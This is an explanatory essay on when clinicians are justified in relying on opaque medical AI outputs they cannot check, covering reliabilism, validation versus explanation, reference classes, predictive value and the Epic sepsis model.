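# Clinical knowledge from AI systems whose answers the clinician cannot check

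## What does it mean that a clinician cannot check an AI's answer?

Clinicians now receive diagnoses, risk estimates and treatment advice from artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and they often have to act before they can find out whether the answer is right. Philosophers ask what could make it reasonable to believe an answer without being able to trace how it was produced, while clinical researchers measure how doctors perform when using these systems and what happens when the systems are wrong.

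In an invented case, a doctor reads the chest CT of a 61-year-old man who has had a cough for two months and finds the lungs clear. The hospital's image software has drawn a box around a six-millimetre spot in the left lung on the same scan and labelled it "suspicious nodule". She looks again and thinks the spot is a blood vessel seen in cross-section. The software gives no reasons for its label. She has to decide this afternoon whether to report the scan as clear, order another one in a few months, or send the man for further tests now.

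Checking the flag could mean following the computation that produced it, reaching the same answer by another method, or waiting to see whether the man turns out to have cancer. A doctor may be able to do one of these and not the others, so saying that she "cannot check" the answer is ambiguous unless we specify which kind of check she cannot do.

### Three kinds of system

The software in the CT case is an image classifier. Its developers start with thousands of images that people have labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the numerical weights of a network until the network's output matches the labels. The developers then measure its accuracy on other labelled images that they did not use in training. Nobody writes a rule such as "a nodule is round and denser than its surroundings".

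A risk score turns entries in the patient's record, such as age, diagnoses, laboratory values and prescriptions, into a number. This is often the probability that the patient will, for example, develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or misuse opioids. Some risk scores are short sums that a doctor could work out on paper. Others come from machine learning and, like the image classifier, contain no readable rules.

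A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is trained on a very large body of writing to predict how a text continues. It composes its answer piece by piece from these predictions, usually with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. Some medical products add a search step. OpenEvidence, an American service for clinicians, retrieves passages from curated sources and generates an answer with citations, according to the systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, discussed the variability of such systems in an August 2026 paper. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, the agency also acknowledged in that paper that some users might not be able to identify incorrect outputs.

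### How many clinicians use them

The best official figure for image classifiers comes from the FDA's list of authorised AI devices. The list had about 1,450 devices in June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), and more than 1,600 by September, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). Most of these devices work on images. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a company release, summarises a peer-reviewed count in which the FDA's radiology panel had reviewed 76.5 per cent of 1,430 records. The list doesn't show how many devices have been sold, how many scans are read with their help, or how many doctors use them.

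Figures on risk scores are even scarcer. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) asked doctors when they would start using AI to predict health risks, gaps in care and treatment outcomes. Of those who thought this use relevant to their practice, 41 per cent expected to be using it by the end of 2026. Nine per cent of respondents did not know which AI tools their practice offered, and a score that runs inside the record system is easy to overlook.

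Surveys of AI use in general report different figures because they ask different questions. In the same survey, which ran in January and February 2026, 72 per cent of American physicians had at least one AI application in their practice; the headline figure of 81 per cent also includes those who were unsure. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39 per cent, while 17 per cent used AI to assist diagnosis. HealthDay's *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (2026) describes a West Health-Gallup survey of 1,007 clinicians, in which 89 per cent had used AI for work in the past year but only 20 per cent had received any formal training. Vaidya (2026), in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, describes a November survey by Doximity, a professional network for doctors, in which more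 than half of physicians used AI daily. The numbers are lower outside the United States. According to Business Standard's *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance*, the publisher Elsevier surveyed 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries and found that 49 per cent used AI at work and 37 per cent considered the tools trustworthy. American respondents were among the least trusting, at 19 per cent.

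Usage logs are better evidence than recollection, and they exist for one language-model product. A study in *JAMA* followed about 950,000 American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners on OpenEvidence. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and that 51.9 per cent of queries concerned clinical decisions. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* notes that three of the study's co-authors work for the company, which also supplied the data.

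Little of this use has passed through device regulation. In early June 2026 the Congressional Research Service found no generative AI device that the FDA had authorised. Later that month the company UpDoc announced what it called the first clearance for software with a patient-facing language model, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026).

### Four obstacles to checking

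**Nobody can follow the process.** A process is epistemically opaque to a person who does not know or cannot follow its relevant steps. The term comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who applied it to computer simulations. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) explain it for medicine with a thought experiment. If a running algorithm were halted at any point, no human could account for its state, explain how it got there, or predict what it would do next. This is because there are too many quantities, and people compute too slowly and forget too much.

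Durán and Jongsma use the researcher Jenna Burrell's distinction between code that a company keeps secret, code that a user lacks the training to read, and code that is too large for anyone to understand. Publishing the code would end the secrecy, and a programming course would teach the user to read it, but neither would help with the problem of scale.

Their clinical example is software that detects skin cancer. A doctor can often verify its diagnosis, for example with a biopsy, but she cannot explain how the software reached it. Opacity by itself therefore does not prevent anyone from checking an answer, but it does rule out going through the steps to look for the mistake.

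**The clinician has no independent way to check the answer.** In the CT case, the doctor can look at the lung. A doctor who reads a score for a patient's risk of opioid misuse has no comparable check, because no physical examination reveals future misuse. *Machine Learning-Induced Epistemic Injustice in Medicine and Healthcare* (Pozzi, 2024) examines this example at length. If the score contradicts what the patient says about himself, the doctor can weigh it only against his word and her own impression. In Pozzi's scenario, she believes the score by default and withholds the prescription.

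Often a clinician cannot check an answer that another clinician could. Sánchez's review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes in which software looked for retinal damage with no specialist reading the images at the point of care. A family doctor using such a system may be unable to read a retinal photograph that an eye specialist could read quickly. Language models extend this situation to much of medicine. TechTarget reports that about 70 per cent of surgeons' queries to OpenEvidence concerned non-surgical topics, on which a surgeon is less able to notice a wrong answer.

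**A clinician may be able to check an answer but not have time to.** Suppose a doctor asks a language model how to adjust a blood thinner for a patient with failing kidneys, and the answer comes with four citations. She is competent to read all four papers, but that would take an hour, and her next patient is due in ten minutes. Under American law, decision-support software can fall outside device regulation if, among other conditions, it enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, as the Congressional Research Service explains. Citations make such a review possible, but they don't ensure that anyone does it.

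Saving time is part of the reason for using AI in screening. MASAI, a large Swedish trial, compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with the standard practice of two readers per image. According to Sánchez, the reading workload fell by 44 per cent with AI support. Requiring people to re-read everything in full would eliminate most of that saving.

**The outcome that would show whether the answer was right comes late or never.** When a reader misses a breast cancer, the tumour may surface months later, between two screening rounds, as what doctors call an interval cancer. The MASAI researchers counted 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading. They could do so only after waiting, and only across a large group of women, so nobody had this information on the day of the scan.

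Sometimes the evidence needed to check the answer never exists. For example, an AI gives a patient a high risk score for sepsis, the doctor gives antibiotics at once, and the patient stays well. Either the treatment prevented sepsis or there was none to prevent, and the patient's course may not show which. By contrast, a second CT scan in some months would probably show whether the man's spot had grown, although the delay may have harmed him by then.

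### Laboratory tests, drugs and specialists

All four obstacles are familiar from parts of medicine that involve no AI.

| Obstacle | Laboratory test | Drug | Specialist's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can follow the process | Rarely: the ward doctor may not know the chemistry, but the laboratory does | Sometimes: the mechanism of some useful drugs is still uncertain | In part: specialists give reasons, but quick recognition is hard to put into words |
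| No route of her own | Yes: nobody sees a potassium level by looking, so she needs a second sample | Yes: one patient's recovery seldom proves that the drug caused it | Often, though she can ask a second specialist |
| No time | In emergencies | Usually: she cannot reread the trials during a visit | Often: a second opinion can take weeks |
| Outcome late or never | Seldom for a present value, often for a marker of future disease | Often for preventive drugs | Often for a prognosis |

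A doctor who refused to act on anything she could not personally check would have to stop practising, so the obstacles to checking are not enough reason to reject AI. But they affect AI differently, because a laboratory analyser supplies data that the clinician interprets, whereas AI systems supply interpretations, as Sánchez observes. The doctor uses the potassium value as one premise in her reasoning, but the box on the CT is already a conclusion about the question she was trying to answer.

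Medicine has also had longer to build substitutes for the checks that an individual doctor cannot make. A trial in thousands of patients can show whether a preventive drug works on average, which no one can see in a single patient. Such trials are scarce for AI devices. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and the literature for every AI device that the FDA had cleared by early December 2025. Lunde found registered prospective trials linked to 34 of the devices, and evaluations on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission for three. A search like this can miss studies that do not name the device, though hardly enough to change the conclusion that few devices have been tested on patient outcomes.

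### Accuracy, justification and truth

A test's sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it clears. Among the women in MASAI, sensitivity for cancer was 80.5 per cent with AI support and 73.8 per cent without it, and specificity was 98.5 per cent in both arms.

The CT doctor cannot tell from sensitivity and specificity alone how likely the flag in front of her is to be right. Suppose the software has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90 per cent each, and 10 in every 1,000 patients like hers have lung cancer. It will flag 9 of the 10 with cancer and 99 of the 990 without it, so 9 of its 108 flags, or about 8 per cent, will be correct. Among 1,000 heavy smokers, 100 of whom have lung cancer, it would produce 90 correct flags and 90 false ones, so a flag would be right half the time.

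Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If the software gives certain spots an 8 per cent probability of being cancer, and about 8 in 100 of them are, it is well calibrated at that level. Good calibration alone does not make a system useful. A system that gave every patient the average risk would be perfectly calibrated overall but could not distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

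All these figures describe many cases, but the doctor has to form a belief about one. A belief is epistemically justified if it is reasonable to hold, whether or not it is true. If she is competent and has read a sharp image carefully, her belief that the lungs are clear is justified, even if the spot is a tumour. If she had tossed a coin instead, her belief might have been true, but it would not have been justified. Whether her belief is reasonable today does not depend on what a biopsy finds next month.

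New information can also remove or weaken the justification for a belief, and philosophers call such information a defeater. The flag is a possible rebutting defeater for her belief that the lungs are clear, because it gives her some reason to think they are not. Suppose a technician then mentions that the software tends to mistake vessels for nodules on images from this scanner. This remark is an undercutting defeater. It gives her a reason to trust the flag less, and so may restore some of her confidence that the lungs are clear, even though it is not evidence about the lungs themselves.

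Suppose she accepts the flag and a colleague asks her why. She cannot point to any feature of the image, because she still sees a vessel. Internalists in the theory of knowledge hold that whatever justifies a belief must be available to the believer when she reflects, so she needs reasons she could in principle give. She cannot give reasons based on how the opaque software works, but she may have others, such as a published test of its accuracy that she has read. Externalists hold that facts she is unaware of can justify her belief. The best-known externalist position, reliabilism, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly yields true beliefs. If that is correct, opacity does not matter in itself, and she could be justified in believing the flag without being able to tell that she is. This would still leave her in an awkward position if she had to explain to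 the patient why he needs a biopsy.

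## Can a reliable system justify a belief that nobody can explain?

The philosopher Alvin Goldman set out the best-known version of reliabilism, process reliabilism, in 1979. It covers everyday ways of forming beliefs, such as seeing, remembering and listening to others. It counts eyesight in good light as reliable, but not wishful thinking. A pedestrian who steps back because she sees a bus coming cannot explain how her brain turned light into that belief, but the belief is still justified.

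Goldman measured reliability by how often a process yields true beliefs. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, prefers to ask how the process would perform over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet. Suppose a sepsis score has been right about its first 30 patients, all young and otherwise healthy. That perfect record is poor evidence of how the score would perform with frail patients in their eighties.

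### Computational reliabilism

Durán first developed computational reliabilism for computer simulations, and Durán and Jongsma extended it to medical AI. They accept that nobody can follow the computation and look outside it for reasons to believe the result. Their example is an imaginary black-box system called dose-AI, which calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that staff are justified in believing a given dose is right because it comes from a system that is right most of the time.

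The formal version of the claim compares two probabilities:

P(next results are trustworthy, given a reliable system) > P(next results are trustworthy, given that earlier ones came from an unreliable process by luck)

Suppose two programs have each given the right dose to 20 patients. One is right 95 per cent of the time, while the other picks at random between two doses and has been lucky. Their records are identical, but the next patient has a 95 per cent chance of getting the correct dose from the first program and a 50 per cent chance from the second. This difference doesn't set a minimum standard, however. A program that is right 60 per cent of the time also beats the random one, but nobody should use it to set chemotherapy doses. How reliable a program must be depends on what a wrong answer would do to the patient.

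A lucky program and a reliable one can have the same record, so the staff need more evidence to tell which one they have. Durán calls such evidence reliability indicators, and the 2021 article adopts four of them from the work on simulations.

- **Verification and validation.** Verification compares the program's answers with known solutions, and validation compares them with data from experiments. The developers of dose-AI could run it on cases whose correct dose is already established, and then check its doses against what happened to real patients.
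- **Robustness analysis.** This tests whether a result reflects something real or is an artefact of how someone built the model. If rounding a patient's weight to the nearest kilogram halves the dose, something is wrong.
- **A history of successful and failed implementations.** Programmers keep methods that have worked and drop those that have failed. Durán's example of failure is Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose badly tested software gave patients radiation overdoses while displaying error messages that its operators could not interpret.
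- **Expert knowledge.** This covers the judgement of the people who build, supervise and use the system. Durán and Jongsma are most interested in this indicator, because medicine depends so heavily on experts.

They also admit that a list made for simulations does not fit medical AI exactly. A simulation usually starts from equations that scientists accept, whereas an image classifier starts from labelled examples. Some indicators therefore need adjusting, and the list still lacks others.

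Durán's 2026 chapter partly fills this gap by sorting indicators into three types. The first is technical performance, which includes how developers collect and clean data and how well the system handles data unlike its training data. The second is how well the system incorporates accepted scientific knowledge. The third is scrutiny by the scientific community. His main example is BenevolentAI, a system that searched biomedical data and research papers and picked out baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers objected that the drug could weaken the body's defences against viruses and harm patients with poor immunity. The team largely accepted the concern, research on the drug continued, and further laboratory tests supported the original proposal. Durán counts this debate among the reasons to believe the system's output.

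Durán wants more than technical performance because of cases like the neural network that two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, and the network scored 0.95 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggests that it had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still denies that the network's output justifies anyone in believing that a person is a criminal.

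Few people would disagree with him, but only one of his two reasons is clearly reliabilist. That reason is that success on a single set of photographs does not show how the network would do on a larger and more varied one. His other reason is that the network has no connection to accepted knowledge about crime. This would count against the network even if it kept being right, and Goldman's theory does not obviously account for it.

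### The argument against transparency

Durán and Jongsma use "transparency" to mean adding a second program that shows people how the first one works. For software that classifies skin lesions, the second program might report that a mole's size, shape and colour led to the label "melanoma". A doctor who reads this report needs a reason to think it is correct, since the second program could have left out a variable that mattered. She cannot follow the second program's computation either, and a third program that explained it would raise the same question.

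This is a good argument against taking an explanation at face value, but it does not show that explanations cannot be tested. If the report attributes a label to colour, developers can change the colour in a thousand images and see whether the labels change. Such a test justifies belief in the explanation by the second program's track record, which is how computational reliabilism justifies belief in the first program's output.

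The argument also does not apply to models that are simple from the start, such as a risk score that a doctor can add up on paper, because they need no second program to explain them. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for reasons like this that medicine should not use black boxes at all. Durán and Jongsma reply that insisting on interpretable models may defeat the purpose of having AI. That depends on how much accuracy a simple model loses at a particular task, so a general argument can't settle the question.

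Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, pointed out an inconsistency in Durán and Jongsma's article. It argues that belief in an output can be justified without transparency, but one passage calls transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) restate that their theory is an alternative to transparency and does not require anyone to examine the algorithm's inner workings, but they do not return to that passage. The reading that best fits the rest of their argument is that a tested explanation is one useful indicator of reliability among several.

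### From believing to acting

Durán and Jongsma's conclusion applies only to belief. To show why, they describe software that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis. Two groups of doctors believe the same high-risk prediction. One group gives antibiotics at once, because the infection could kill the baby. The other waits for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects worth accepting only if the baby will fall ill. Both groups put safety first. The first will treat some babies who would have stayed well, and the second will treat some sick babies too late. A more accurate prediction would reduce both kinds of mistake, but doctors would still have to decide how to weigh one against the other.

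If software ranks cancer treatments by how much they prolong life, its ranking may be wrong for a patient who mainly wants to avoid suffering. Durán and Jongsma attribute this problem to a lack of choice, not to opacity, and propose that such software offer a range of suitable treatments with their risks.

Véliz and colleagues doubt that facts and values can be separated so neatly. When an opaque system recommends a course of chemotherapy, doctor and patient cannot find out whether the recommendation depends on assumptions about how much pain is tolerable or how much a longer life is worth. Even a diagnosis may rest on a view about what counts as a normal body. Listing several treatments does not fully solve this, because the same hidden assumptions could determine which treatments are left out and how the rest are ordered.

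### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London made an influential argument for accepting opaque systems in 2019. Doctors already rely on treatments they cannot explain, such as lithium, which stabilises mood for reasons that are still uncertain. *Epistemic authority and medical AI* (Kerasidou and Kerasidou, 2025) summarises his view as being that the ability to explain how a result comes about should matter less than the ability to produce it.

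The history of surgery gives this view some support. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, on the theory that taking more tissue would prevent the cancer from returning. Trials of smaller operations eventually showed that this theory, though easy to understand, was wrong.

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) describes the reasoning behind medical reliabilism as an appeal to consistency. If medicine accepts lithium based on trials, it should judge machine learning by the same evidential standards and tolerate the same kinds of opacity. But the comparison works only if a trial of software establishes what a trial of a drug does, and the two kinds of trial differ in several ways.

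A drug trial tests a fixed substance, so the lithium a patient takes today is chemically the same as the lithium in the trials. Véliz and colleagues make this point about aspirin, whose mechanism stays constant while many algorithms change as they receive new data. A developer can avoid the problem by freezing the software, but the old trial may not apply to later versions. Frozen software can also go out of date when scanners, patients or treatments change. Drugs can have this problem too, since antibiotics stop working when bacteria become resistant.

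Drug trials also usually measure what happens to patients, whereas many software tests compare the software's answers with experts' labels. Lunde's search for trials of AI devices suggests that few devices have the kind of evidence that made lithium acceptable. Unlike a swallowed tablet, a prediction affects the patient only through what someone does with it. A trial of diagnostic software therefore tests the software together with its users, and the result may not hold in a hospital where doctors use it differently.

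*Machine learning in medicine* argues that if software begins to make high-risk decisions in place of clinicians, it will raise legal and ethical questions that the methods for appraising drugs do not fully cover. It concludes that medicine should pursue interpretability as well as empirical testing.

London's analogy shows that opacity alone is no reason to reject a system. But a system has the same standing as lithium only if it has been tested in trials like a drug's and has not changed in important ways since.

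### The Validation View and the Explanation View

*On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) defines the two main positions on when clinicians may use opaque systems.

| Position | Definition |
|---|---|
| Validation View | If a black-box device has passed validation by the standards for the safety and reliability of drugs and devices, a clinician is justified in using its output in decision-making. |
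| Explanation View | A clinician is justified in using a black-box output in decision-making only if someone offers her a post hoc explanation that enables her to understand why the system produced it. |

A post hoc explanation is one that a separate method produces after the system answers. On the Validation View, validating a system is enough to justify believing its answers, while the Explanation View requires an explanation. The two views conflict over a validated device that comes without one.

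The best case for the Validation View combines the drug analogy with a worry that explanations mislead. One common explanation is a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that influenced the answer. In the CT case, a heat map might show bright red over the spot in the left lung, but it would not show what about the spot mattered. The doctor would probably assume that the software had responded to whatever she herself looks for in a nodule, such as an irregular edge. Holm discusses this problem as the "interpretability gap". Defenders of validation would rather see evidence from many different populations that the system improves patients' health and does not disadvantage marginalised groups, which no heat map can provide.

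Holm thinks better methods may close the gap, for example by adding text that names the features the system relied on. Critics also say that post hoc explanations are false because they simplify the system they describe. Holm answers that useful scientific models simplify too. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as points that do not attract each other, but it still helps explain why heating a sealed container raises the pressure inside. Holm acknowledges that this comparison sets a demanding standard, because scientists have tested the gas law thoroughly and know roughly when it fails. Clinicians would need similar evidence about explanations of medical AI before trusting them in the same way.

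The positive case for the Explanation View rests on shared decision-making, the ideal that doctor and patient deliberate together using the same information. Holm borrows an example from the philosophers Bjerring and Busch in which an opaque system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer, recommends removing both breasts, and lists the likely side effects. She asks why this would be better than a smaller operation. Her doctor can tell her only that the system is very accurate, which gives them nothing to deliberate about.

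The example is persuasive, but an explanation of the software may not be what the woman lacks. Durán and Jongsma hold that doctors must be able to explain what the suggested treatments would mean for the patient, not how the algorithm ranked them. She presumably wants to know how women in her situation have fared after each operation. She could learn this from a good clinical study without any explanation of the software, and a list of the variables that affected the ranking would help her only if it led to that information.

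Holm's conclusion is also milder than the definition of the Explanation View suggests. Holm accepts that validation can give a clinician good reason to think the system is right, and that in some cases the clinician may defer to it on that basis alone. The demand for explanation applies to decisions that doctor and patient should share. One can therefore accept computational reliabilism about belief and still require explanations for a decision about a mastectomy.

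### Who needs to have the evidence?

A doctor on a ward rarely knows who labelled the training images, how the developers tested the software, or whether last month's update changed it. Whether this matters depends on how we read computational reliabilism. Durán now defines belief in an output as justified if the output came from a reliable system. On this definition, the doctor's belief can be justified even if she has no access to these indicators of reliability. However, the definition cannot help her decide whether to believe a particular system, because an unreliable one with equally impressive marketing would look the same to her.

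The 2021 article instead refers to offering reasons for trusting the algorithm. If the indicators are supposed to be the doctor's reasons, she must know about at least some of them, but Durán acknowledges that people have only limited access to some indicators.

In their published response, Durán and Jongsma say a physician should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable given the diagnostic procedure, and to understand the input data and their quality. They agree with another commentator, Lang, that expecting her to be a programmer as well would be too much. This minimum suits the CT doctor, who can look at the lung herself. It is much less useful to a doctor reading a score for opioid misuse, or to a family doctor who cannot interpret a retinal photograph. Those doctors can notice that an input is missing or that an image is blurred, but they have trouble judging whether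 the output is reasonable.

Grote, in a commentary on the original article, pointed to systems that report how uncertain their answers are. Durán and Jongsma accept these estimates as a further indicator, but agree with Grote that they are not enough alone. A family doctor could send a patient to a specialist whenever the software reported high uncertainty about the retina. This would protect the patient only if the reported uncertainty tended to be high when the software was wrong.

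The response also stresses that the list of indicators is open to additions and that different indicators support different degrees of trust. This flexibility makes the theory hard to refute, because its defenders can answer a complaint about missing evidence by adding that evidence to the list. It also makes the theory hard to apply. Durán's 2026 chapter leaves open how much weight each indicator should have and what to do when they conflict, so a hospital committee could satisfy most of them and still not know whether that was enough.

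### Right for reasons that will stop holding

A system can be accurate because of a pattern that happens to hold in the data it learned from. Durán cites an image classifier that told huskies from wolves partly by whether there was snow in the background. Véliz and colleagues imagine a medical equivalent, in which pollution from a factory raises the risk of severe cancer in one district. An opaque system learns to diagnose severe cancer whenever a scan from that district is ambiguous, and at first it is right to do so. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the system still makes the same diagnosis, and some patients have surgery for tumours that would never have harmed them.

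Nobody may notice the overtreatment, because a patient who recovers after unnecessary surgery looks like one whom surgery has cured. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised controlled trials could reveal it, not Durán and Jongsma's indicators. Since the list of indicators is open-ended, a reliabilist could add randomised trials to it. That would answer the objection in theory, but a trial that ended before the factory closed would not have revealed the problem.

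Durán accepts that reliability can be local and temporary. His example is Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched, or nearly matched, what local clinicians thought best. On his account, a system that keeps failing is no longer reliable, and its outputs no longer justify belief. That seems correct, but it gives a doctor no warning before the failures accumulate. Detecting such failures for particular patients is partly a statistical problem for staff.

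An explanation could help here even if justified belief does not require one. If the staff had known that the system relied on the patient's district, they would have had a reason to test it again when the factory closed. Grote considers opacity a problem partly because it can prevent a system from generalising to new settings. For this reason, Grote prefers models that are interpretable by design to both post hoc explanation and reliabilism.

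### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys, who coined the term "epistemic opacity", objects to judging reliability by success rate alone. Suppose dose-AI is right for 9,999 patients and gives the next one ten times the correct dose. Its success rate is 99.99 per cent, but most oncologists would stop using it immediately. Humphreys calls such failures statistically insignificant but serious errors. He argues that one can be enough to stop judging a system reliable, even if the overall success rate hardly changes.

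Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, regards this as a serious challenge. He replies that such errors happen when a reliability indicator is inadequate, incorrect or missing, and he sets out when people should suspend, revise or override their judgement of a system. One of his examples is the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its guidance software reused a module that had worked on every flight of the earlier Ariane 4, but the new rocket's horizontal velocity was too large a number for the module to store. Formal verification, a mathematical check of whether a program behaves as specified, would have exposed the fault.

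This defence works best when engineers can trace an error to a particular line of code. With a neural network, they may never learn why it multiplied one dose by ten, and then they cannot say which indicator failed or whether the error will recur. A hospital would probably add a simple rule that blocks any dose above a set limit. This rule makes the hospital's whole procedure more reliable without making the network easier to understand.

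### Is an accurate answer medical knowledge?

Kerasidou and Kerasidou argue that even very accurate software does not provide the kind of knowledge that medicine seeks. They define an epistemic authority as a source so much better placed to answer a question that one may accept its answer instead of weighing the evidence oneself. Following the philosopher Dylan Popowicz, they attribute a doctor's authority to the method she has learned, not to her personally. That method, they say, uses observations to test hypotheses about causes. Machine learning searches large amounts of data for correlations, often without any prior theory, and what it finds may hold only in the setting the data came from. They conclude that medical AI should remain a tool under the authority of medical practice as long as medicine seeks to establish why something is the case and not only whether it is.

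They also answer London directly. They agree that doctors often act without knowing the causes, but they argue that medicine treats this ignorance as a gap to close, and that randomised trials are one way of closing it. In their view, accepting something merely because it works may be sensible in practice, but it does not give an epistemic reason for belief.

However, "works" is ambiguous in this argument. Lithium works if patients become more stable, whereas a cancer classifier works if its answers are mostly true, which a reliabilist would say is an epistemic reason to believe them. The appeal to randomised trials is also weaker than it seems, because a trial can show that lithium causes an improvement without showing how. A trial could also show that using a certain program causes patients to live longer, even if the program remained a black box.

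The objection is stronger when an answer depends on a causal claim that nobody has tested. Durán discusses a neural network that predicted the risk from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically accurate because hospitals tended to send these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A doctor who sent them home because of their low scores would have removed the care that made the prediction true. The network could reliably predict who would die under the usual treatment, but not what would happen if doctors changed that treatment because of its score.

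## How can anyone tell that a system is reliable for this patient?

The pneumonia network reliably predicted who would die under the usual treatment, but not who could safely go home. Other systems have similar limits, because reliability is the share of right answers in some class of cases. Developers can measure that share in thousands of scans, but the CT doctor wants to know about one man with a cough, who belongs to many classes at once.

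### One patient, many classes

Suppose the software correctly classifies 90 per cent of all spots on chest CTs, 80 per cent of spots on images from this hospital's scanner, and 55 per cent of small spots beside blood vessels. The spot in the man's left lung belongs to all three groups. All three figures are correct, but they justify very different degrees of confidence in the flag.

Philosophers call this the generality problem. Reliabilism ties justification to the reliability of a type of process, but the process behind any one belief belongs to many types. PhilPapers' *The generality problem for reliabilism* gives the example of someone who believes she is looking at a computer. Her belief comes from visual perception, from visual perception in good conditions, and from visual perception in good conditions at this place and time. If the type is so narrow that it contains only this case,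 it is perfectly reliable whenever the belief is true, and justification becomes the same thing as truth. A type as broad as "using medical software" gives a reliability figure that combines excellent systems with useless ones.

The philosophers Conee and Feldman require any solution to be principled. A reliabilist may not first decide whether the belief in each case seems justified and then pick the description that gives that result. Goldman had already noticed the problem in 1979, and an overview on the philosophy archive PhilArchive leaves open whether anyone has solved it. Computational reliabilism has the same problem, because evidence from one class of scans supports belief about another only if the two are alike in relevant ways.

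A similar puzzle in statistics is called the reference class problem. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* discusses what a doctor could mean by telling a patient he has a 10 per cent chance of a stroke in the next five years. The figure might be the frequency of strokes among men of his age, but the frequency among smokers or marathon runners would be different, and he may belong to all three groups. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller proposed treating the 10 per cent as a degree of belief about this one patient. But according to the article, the doctor must still decide which facts should determine her degree of belief, so she has to choose a class anyway.

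The narrowest class may contain too few cases to give a reliable figure. The 90 per cent figure for all spots might come from 10,000 cases and the 55 per cent figure for small spots beside vessels from only 20, of which the software got 11 right. With so few cases, the true rate for those small spots could easily be anywhere between a third and three quarters. A sensible compromise is to use the narrowest class that contains enough cases, and then adjust for anything else known about the patient. The poor record on small spots beside vessels, though based on few cases, gives the CT doctor an undercutting defeater for the flag. This compromise is not the principled solution that Conee and Feldman want, because how many cases are "enough" depends partly on how bad a mistake would be.

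### The same test in two clinics

The CT software's flags were right more often among heavy smokers, because more of them had lung cancer. The probability that a positive result is right, known as the positive predictive value, is

(sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

where prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease. Suppose a system with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent runs in a specialist clinic, where 10 per cent of patients have the disease, and in a general practice, where 1 per cent do.

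| Among 10,000 patients | Specialist clinic | General practice |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct positive results | 900 | 90 |
| False positive results | 450 | 495 |
| Positive results that are right | 67% | 15% |
| Negative results that are right | 98.8% | 99.9% |

The software is the same in both places, but in general practice there are far more healthy people for it to flag by mistake. A positive result there still raises the probability of disease from 1 per cent to 15 per cent, but it may justify only a second test, whereas the same result in the specialist clinic would justify treatment. The negative results in general practice look impressive mainly because so few patients were ill, and a system that cleared everyone there would be right 99 per cent of the time.

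This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both clinics. They may not be, because specialists tend to see more advanced disease, which is often easier to detect.

### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a risk score for sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers published an external validation, a test of the score on patients whose data had not been used to build it. That study and several later ones found that the score distinguished poorly between patients who would develop sepsis and those who would not, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

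The usual measure of this ability is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first Epic model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations. One likely reason for the poor results is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert that depends on that order comes too late to help.

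Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own patients' records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. It did better than the first version at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 still used the old one.

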